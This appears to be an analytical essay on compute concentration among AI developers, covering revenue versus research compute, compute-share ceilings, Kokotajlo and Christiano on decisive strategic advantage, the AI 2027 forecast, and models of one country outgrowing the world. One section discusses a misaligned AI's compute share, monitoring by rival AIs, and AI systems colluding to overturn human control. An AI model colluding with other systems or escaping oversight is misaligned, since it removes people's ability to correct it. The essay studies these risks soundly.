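### Customers and researchers need the same chips

The revenue loop can slow the research loop, because a developer has to use some of its chips to earn the money to buy more. For example, a developer with 100 units of compute might put 60 into R&D and 40 into serving customers, roughly Anthropic's split in 2025. If its compute quadruples in a year while its customers' demand for compute grows tenfold, meeting that demand would take all 400 units and leave none for R&D.

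Serving customers also becomes more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grows 4.6-fold a year and raw compute grows 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of compute can do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. At that rate, customers would need about 225 of the developer's 400 units. That would leave 175 for its researchers, 2.9 times what they had before. A rival whose total compute grew at the same rate, but which gained fewer customers, could quadruple its R&D compute.

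A developer can instead turn customers away, but it then gives up revenue and may lose those customers for good. Anthropic tightened usage limits in the spring and suffered frequent outages. Second Thoughts reports that botched attempts to free up capacity made Claude Code worse at least three times.

A cloud company controls some of the compute that serves customers, so that compute can't move to research. Compute moves easily within research. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, compute for one kind of training on that class of model fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models.

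### When the spare compute runs out

A developer can grow faster than the world's compute only while there are other users to take compute from. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute, close to OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at the end of 2025. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so after t years their share is

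20% × (4/3)^t

| Years from the start | Combined share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 41% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 5.6 | 100% |

Epoch AI rounds these results to a doubling in 2.5 years and about 80% within five years. If the five largest developers all grew this fast from the 38% they used at the end of 2025, their combined share would reach 100% in about 3.4 years.

Once the two developers use nearly all the world's compute, the growth of their combined compute depends on how fast the world makes chips. Quadrupling that compute every year would require total AI investment to more than double annually, even as chips deliver more compute per dollar. Investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks investment could grow that fast only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

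This ceiling applies to their combined compute, so one of them could still gain at the other's expense. Suppose the leader has 50% of the world's compute and its rival has 30%. If the leader takes 10 percentage points from the rival, its advantage grows from 1.7-fold to threefold without any increase in global production. But the rival would have strong reason to bid against it, and the leader could no longer grow by displacing users who care less about frontier AI.

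Frontier AI revenue also has a ceiling. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, as You and Bye point out. Growth may already have slowed a little during 2026, when the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

### The evidence for a widening gap

The condition for divergence looks different depending on which developers one compares.

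| Comparison | Evidence that leading makes compute grow faster | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic now earns more, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold | OpenAI led in both compute and revenue in 2024, and its compute advantage then shrank from about 1.8-fold to 1.46-fold in 2025 |
| These two and smaller AI companies | OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's in 2025, and no other company that mainly develops models had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue at Epoch AI's last count | OpenAI cut prices on two models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones |
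| These two and Google or Meta | Strong sales of coding agents help the two leaders rent more of the world's compute | Google and Meta can pay for chips out of advertising, so they don't need the best model to keep buying |

The evidence is strongest for smaller AI companies, which have neither the leaders' revenue nor another large business to pay for chips. Success also attracts investors and skilled staff, as Second Thoughts notes, and this has kept OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of these companies for several years. Some of that advantage came from good management and early luck rather than compute.

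Between the two leaders, selling a better product has made compute grow faster, but having more compute has not yet done so. A compute lead would start to widen if the developer with the most compute also had the better product, which could happen soon. If Anthropic's spending is now 80% of OpenAI's and current growth rates continue, Anthropic will pass OpenAI in about nine months and spend 2.4 times as much three years after that. OpenAI could prevent this by winning back customers, much as Anthropic won them despite having fewer chips.

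## Whether exclusive compute could put one developer out of reach

A developer's lead can widen for years while its rivals can still hold it back by acting together. To get out of their reach, the developer has to keep outgrowing all of them combined until even their joint efforts can't hold it back. It also has to keep its compute while suppliers, governments and competitors have good reasons to interfere.

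Writers on AI risk call a lead that puts one developer out of reach a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough to let the developer take over the world, whether or not it ever does.

### Hoarding or selling

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could reach this point even if AI progress was gradual. He started from Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the higher speed. He estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would get this opportunity.

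In his model, every project can use all published ideas and its own secret ones. The leader therefore needs only the largest stock of secret ideas, and doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors could support a secretive project for about five years. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

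In the comments under the post, Kokotajlo asked Christiano whether, if AI progress were just a matter of compute, the project with the most compute would pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano replied that having more compute than all the others combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending, which would make it a "coalition of states" rather than a project. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant more compute than any single rival. Christiano had already considered that case, arguing that if a project with a small share of the world's compute could win just by being the largest, investors would be missing an enormous opportunity to build bigger projects. He wanted to know why they would miss it.

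Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) quotes Christiano's concession that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

Christiano's point about spending assumes that by the time AI is powerful enough to matter, computing will take up much of the world's budget. In 2026, AI investment is only about 1% of world output. Buying half of that would cost roughly $500 billion a year, which is ten times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but a large state could easily afford it. Buying that much would also drive up prices. Either AI compute is not yet decisive, or it is badly underpriced, an exception Christiano allowed for.

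His other reply was that a company that hoards its technology gives up revenue it could spend on compute and further development, so it falls behind companies that sell access. Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run, since investors or a rich parent company can cover the losses for years. He also doubted that anyone could take over the world by selling products, because governments would tax or nationalize the company, or others would copy it.

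Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that even Google could pay for years of hoarding in an economy growing that fast, when AI research might take a tenth of world output. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a problem, since people rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be poor compared with the next year's investors. But a government could get around it by letting publicly available AI drive the economy, taxing the proceeds and funding a secret project whose budget grew with everyone else's income.

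Wei Dai also suggested that companies could sell access to their AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic have done roughly this. Anthropic's rise supports Christiano's view that selling pays for growth, since its rapid revenue growth and the funding that came with it helped it secure more compute. But Anthropic also kept many of its methods secret, so a developer can sell access and still keep some of its work to itself. What does leak gets out mainly through distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the outputs of the one being sold.

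### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later concluded that his original argument was wrong. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 120 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 40 ideas a year, which puts it three years behind. If AI speeds up everyone's research tenfold, the rival gains 400 ideas a year and needs less than four months to gain those 120. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 1,200 secret ideas.

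If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the leader would find new ones faster, but its time lead would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, however, most of its acceleration comes from ideas that also speed up its rivals, and its time lead shrinks dramatically.

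He still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to get out of its competitors' reach. If we count only the five largest developers and assume that each one's share of research matched its share of compute, OpenAI was close to that level at the end of 2025, with 28%. DeepMind was also close, with 26%, but the two could not both have gotten out of reach of each other.

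### How large a share is enough

A simple calculation shows how compute and software combine. Let s be a developer's share of the world's AI compute, and let e be how much useful work its models do per chip compared with everyone else's. The developer produces more than all the others combined if

s × e > 1 − s, or e > (1 − s)/s

With 12% of the world's compute, its models have to be 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3 times, as productive per chip as the others.

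| Share of world compute | Productivity needed per chip, relative to everyone else | Who had about this share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | |
| 12% | 7.3 times | OpenAI |
| 20% | 4 times | |
| 25% | 3 times | Google, counting all the chips it owned |
| 38% | 1.6 times | The five largest developers together |
| 50% | Any edge at all | Nobody |

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% of operating compute, so the edge it needed was between about 6 and 9 times.

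To gain a 7.3-fold edge from software, a developer would need a lead of about 10 months if software efficiency improves tenfold a year, or about 19 months if it improves 3.5-fold a year. By comparison, no model since GPT-4 has held first place for much more than three months at a time. These rates of improvement are for training efficiency, so they are only a rough guide to gains in how much work a finished model does per chip.

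If everyone's software is equally good, e is 1 and only a developer with more than half the world's compute can outproduce everyone else combined. If progress is strictly compute-bound, a developer with 12% would therefore find it very hard to escape, though smaller rivals would also find it hard to catch up with that developer. The parity argument is right that compute limits protect the world from a small project, but they don't protect it from one that acquires most of the chips.

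The calculation treats all the other chips as if they were used to compete with the leader, but many are used to select advertisements or generate images. Against the other four large developers alone, OpenAI would have needed an edge of only 2.5 times. The owners of chips used for other work could switch them to frontier AI in an emergency, but only if they noticed the danger in time and had models worth running.

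AI work also doesn't simply add up. A better model may solve a problem that no number of weaker ones can, which would lower the share of compute the leader needs. Other tasks depend on factories, laboratories or human approval, so extra AI work helps them less. Even if the leader outproduces everyone else for a year, it isn't out of reach if its compute then grows more slowly than theirs.

### The compute in AI 2027

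In the AI 2027 scenario's *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year to reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The two or three largest developers each use 15% to 20% of it. China's share stays at about 12%, but its compute moves toward a single national project.

The forecast dates from April 2025, so the figures for the end of 2025 offer an early test.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate or plan |
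|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, of which 12–16 million were running |
| Leading developer, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million H100e, at the forecast growth rate | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's power, end of 2027 | About 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW, according to OpenAI's internal forecast |
| China's share | About 12% by the end of 2027, largely in one project | About 10%, split among dozens of developers |

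The forecast has been mostly accurate so far, except that China's compute is still divided. The 15% to 20% share is also plausible. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Its share will reach 19% by the end of 2027 if its compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world total triples, but will stay at 11% if its compute grows only as fast as the total.

But these shares alone would not put any developer out of reach. A leader with 20% of compute and a rival with 15% are only about six weeks apart if their software is equally good and effective compute grows tenfold a year. A unified Chinese project with 12% would be less than three months behind the leader. To outproduce everyone else combined, a leader with 15% to 20% would need models 4 to 5.7 times as productive per chip as its rivals' models. In AI 2027, that kind of edge comes from AIs that do research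 and rapidly improve the leader's software, but someone who thinks progress is compute-bound doubts that they could improve it so quickly.

The scenario also assumes that the leader gradually shifts compute away from its customers. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 it will use only about 20% of its chips to serve customers and about 35% for experiments. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025. With customer demand growing as fast as it did in 2026, a developer that made this change would give up a lot of revenue, and Christiano's objection to hoarding would apply.

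### How many AI workers each side can field

A developer can copy an existing model at almost no cost, but running each copy takes chips. Dean estimates that by the end of 2027 the leading developer could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Its total compute would be 15 to 20 million H100e, so 6% is about a million, or roughly one H100e per copy.

A rival with a tenth of the chips and equally efficient software could run 100,000 copies on 6% of its compute. It could match the leader's million copies by using 60%, but that would leave little for experiments, training and customers. If its models needed four times as much compute for the same work, it could run only about 400,000 copies even if it used all its chips.

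These numbers matter for the common hope that no single misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could do much harm, because many other systems of nearly equal ability would watch it, compete with it and help people stop it. Kokotajlo describes a version in which other projects always have AI that is only slightly less powerful, and coalitions hold back the frontrunner.

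Protection against a misaligned AI system depends partly on who has the inference compute. If the system runs on 12% of the world's chips and everyone else has equally good AI, the others can run about seven AI workers for each of its own. If it runs on half the chips, they can only match it. Even a hundred competing companies would offer little protection if together they had only 1% of the chips.

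Having many AIs is not enough, though, because a million copies of one model may share the same flaw, and then they would not be independent checks. The AIs would also have to side with people. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo worried that powerful AI systems might instead join together and overturn human control. Dividing the chips among more developers would do little to prevent that if their systems had similar flaws.

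### Who can take the compute away

A developer can most easily keep exclusive access to chips it owns, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute, so a developer that rented every other chip would have only 29%. To get past half, it would have to rent a large part of what at least some of the hyperscalers own, and several of them compete with it.

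Google comes closest to being able to move out of its rivals' reach on its own. But even if it took back every chip it owned, its models would need to be three times as productive as everyone else's to do so. Taking back the chips could still strengthen Google and weaken Anthropic, which would lose one of its main suppliers.

Long contracts protect a developer that rents chips, because the supplier can't legally give them to someone else while the contract runs. But a supplier that breaks a contract usually has to pay damages rather than provide the chips, and it might choose to pay if it expected the developer to get out of competitors' reach. Some contracts also let the supplier end them at short notice, as Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX do.

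Suppliers have reasons to keep selling even to a dangerous competitor. The leader may be their best customer, and some of them own part of it. Each supplier knows that if it refuses, another may take the business. Supplier power is therefore most useful if the lead becomes obvious early and several suppliers react at once. A developer could delay that reaction by keeping its best models private.

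Chipmakers can also decide who gets scarce hardware. In March 2026, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines Lab announced a partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, targeting early 2027, according to FutureSearch. Even at the efficiency of the older GB200, a gigawatt would provide about 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Nvidia has a commercial interest in deals like this because it would have little bargaining power in a market with one dominant buyer. An exclusive deal between a leading developer and a major chipmaker would instead direct scarce hardware to the leader and leave less for its rivals.

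A government could end a company's exclusive control of its chips by seizing or redirecting them, though in the United States it would face the legal obstacles described earlier. It could also create exclusive control by giving everyone's chips to one project. Whether state intervention keeps one developer from getting out of reach depends on who controls the project afterward.

Rivals could pool their compute too. At the end of 2025, the other four large developers together had 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would hold, because members would have to keep their discoveries from the leader, and leaks would increase as more people knew about them. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries together could usually defeat the strongest but rarely unite to do it. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength instead, which would still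 keep any one developer from getting out of reach.

His point about leaks matters less when progress is compute-bound. A leader can steal a coalition's ideas, but it can't use the coalition's chips.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could also become dominant through economic growth. Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the analysis speculative and leaves out military intervention.

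Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country that is eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, Davidson argues, output can pay for more workers, who produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating. He illustrates this with

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Suppose an economy's growth rate is k times its size, where k is a constant, so the larger economy grows faster. If the leader starts with 60 units of output, the rest of the world has 40, and k is 1/600 per year, the leader's economy initially grows at 10% a year and the rest of the world's at 6.7%.

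| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so it can describe only a limited period. It also assumes that the two economies don't trade with or copy each other.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. He thinks the United States might reach that share alone, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

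No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines output falling by two-thirds on both sides. If it then doubled at least once a year, the leader would recover quickly and still have more than half of total output. The leader could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

Davidson thinks copying could keep a leading country from outgrowing the rest of the world. Countries that are behind can adopt technology without inventing it, and companies in the leading country would compete to sell it to them. An American AI company might tell workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, for example, but the robots would still be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led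 bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries is the most likely to make that effort.

Kokotajlo disagreed in a discussion of the article, arguing that people who take apart a new product still work at human speed, so the leader will have moved on by the time they understand it. Davidson replied that followers would have AI to help them copy. Who is right depends on how far the followers' AI is behind the leader's, which depends partly on the followers' chips.

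Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different objection, that economic dominance doesn't give a country control over nuclear powers. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable those weapons.

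A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could stay ahead even after others had copied its technology. Davidson doubts that claiming resources in space would make a country dominant in the first place, unless the first to arrive could take nearly all of them.

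Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first have to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by using a temporary software lead to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI compute. Then, before a rival caught up, it would need to build more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Starting from $1 trillion, the company would pass that in nine months if its capital doubled every month, since 2⁹ is 512. If its capital doubled once a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would take almost nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if a software explosion came first. He considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the world this way.

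### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, models a similar question. It examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work humans can, turns into lasting economic dominance. The model compares a leading bloc of countries with a following one. It assumes that AI can completely replace human labor and stays under its owners' control.

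It tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (x), use of AI across the economy (z), hardware (h) and income (y), all on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

- change in x = λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)
- change in z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if it does)
- change in h = λh × h + μ × y

A negative λ means a gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. The other parameters link the gaps. Using AI more widely improves it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware limits AI use (τ).

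The technology gap can grow by itself if λx is positive, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, the gaps can still widen through the links between them. When hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, this happens if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, where β is 0.9 and both λx and λh are −0.2, the gaps widen if μ is above about 0.036. In the simulations, μ ranges from 0.003, roughly today's level of spending on AI infrastructure, to 0.1, a wartime effort of about 10% of GDP. If β is only 0.2, μ has to exceed 0.1 for the gaps to widen. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader when its extra income buys enough chips and using those chips improves its AI.

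Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameters and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In 20% to 24% of the runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the gaps between the leader and the follower tended to close. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gaps tended to widen, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

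These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The range for λx runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs begin with an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, 82, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. In 80 of those 82, the main cause was income that paid for more hardware.

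The runs without an explosion most closely match compute-bound progress. They suggest that reinvestment in hardware can produce extreme dominance, but only in a small part of the range Sytsma tested. The 5% figure is uncertain because nobody has good data on β or ρ, and the model leaves out alliances and many other ways a follower might respond.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. One package of policies restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and made its infrastructure harder to expand. In its strongest form, this package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion and 12% of cases with one. A package that limited the spread of the leader's AI to other markets prevented the gap in 19% and about 1% of cases, respectively. Acting earlier generally helped, especially during an intelligence explosion,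 though using the strongest chip restrictions early still worked in only about a quarter of those cases.
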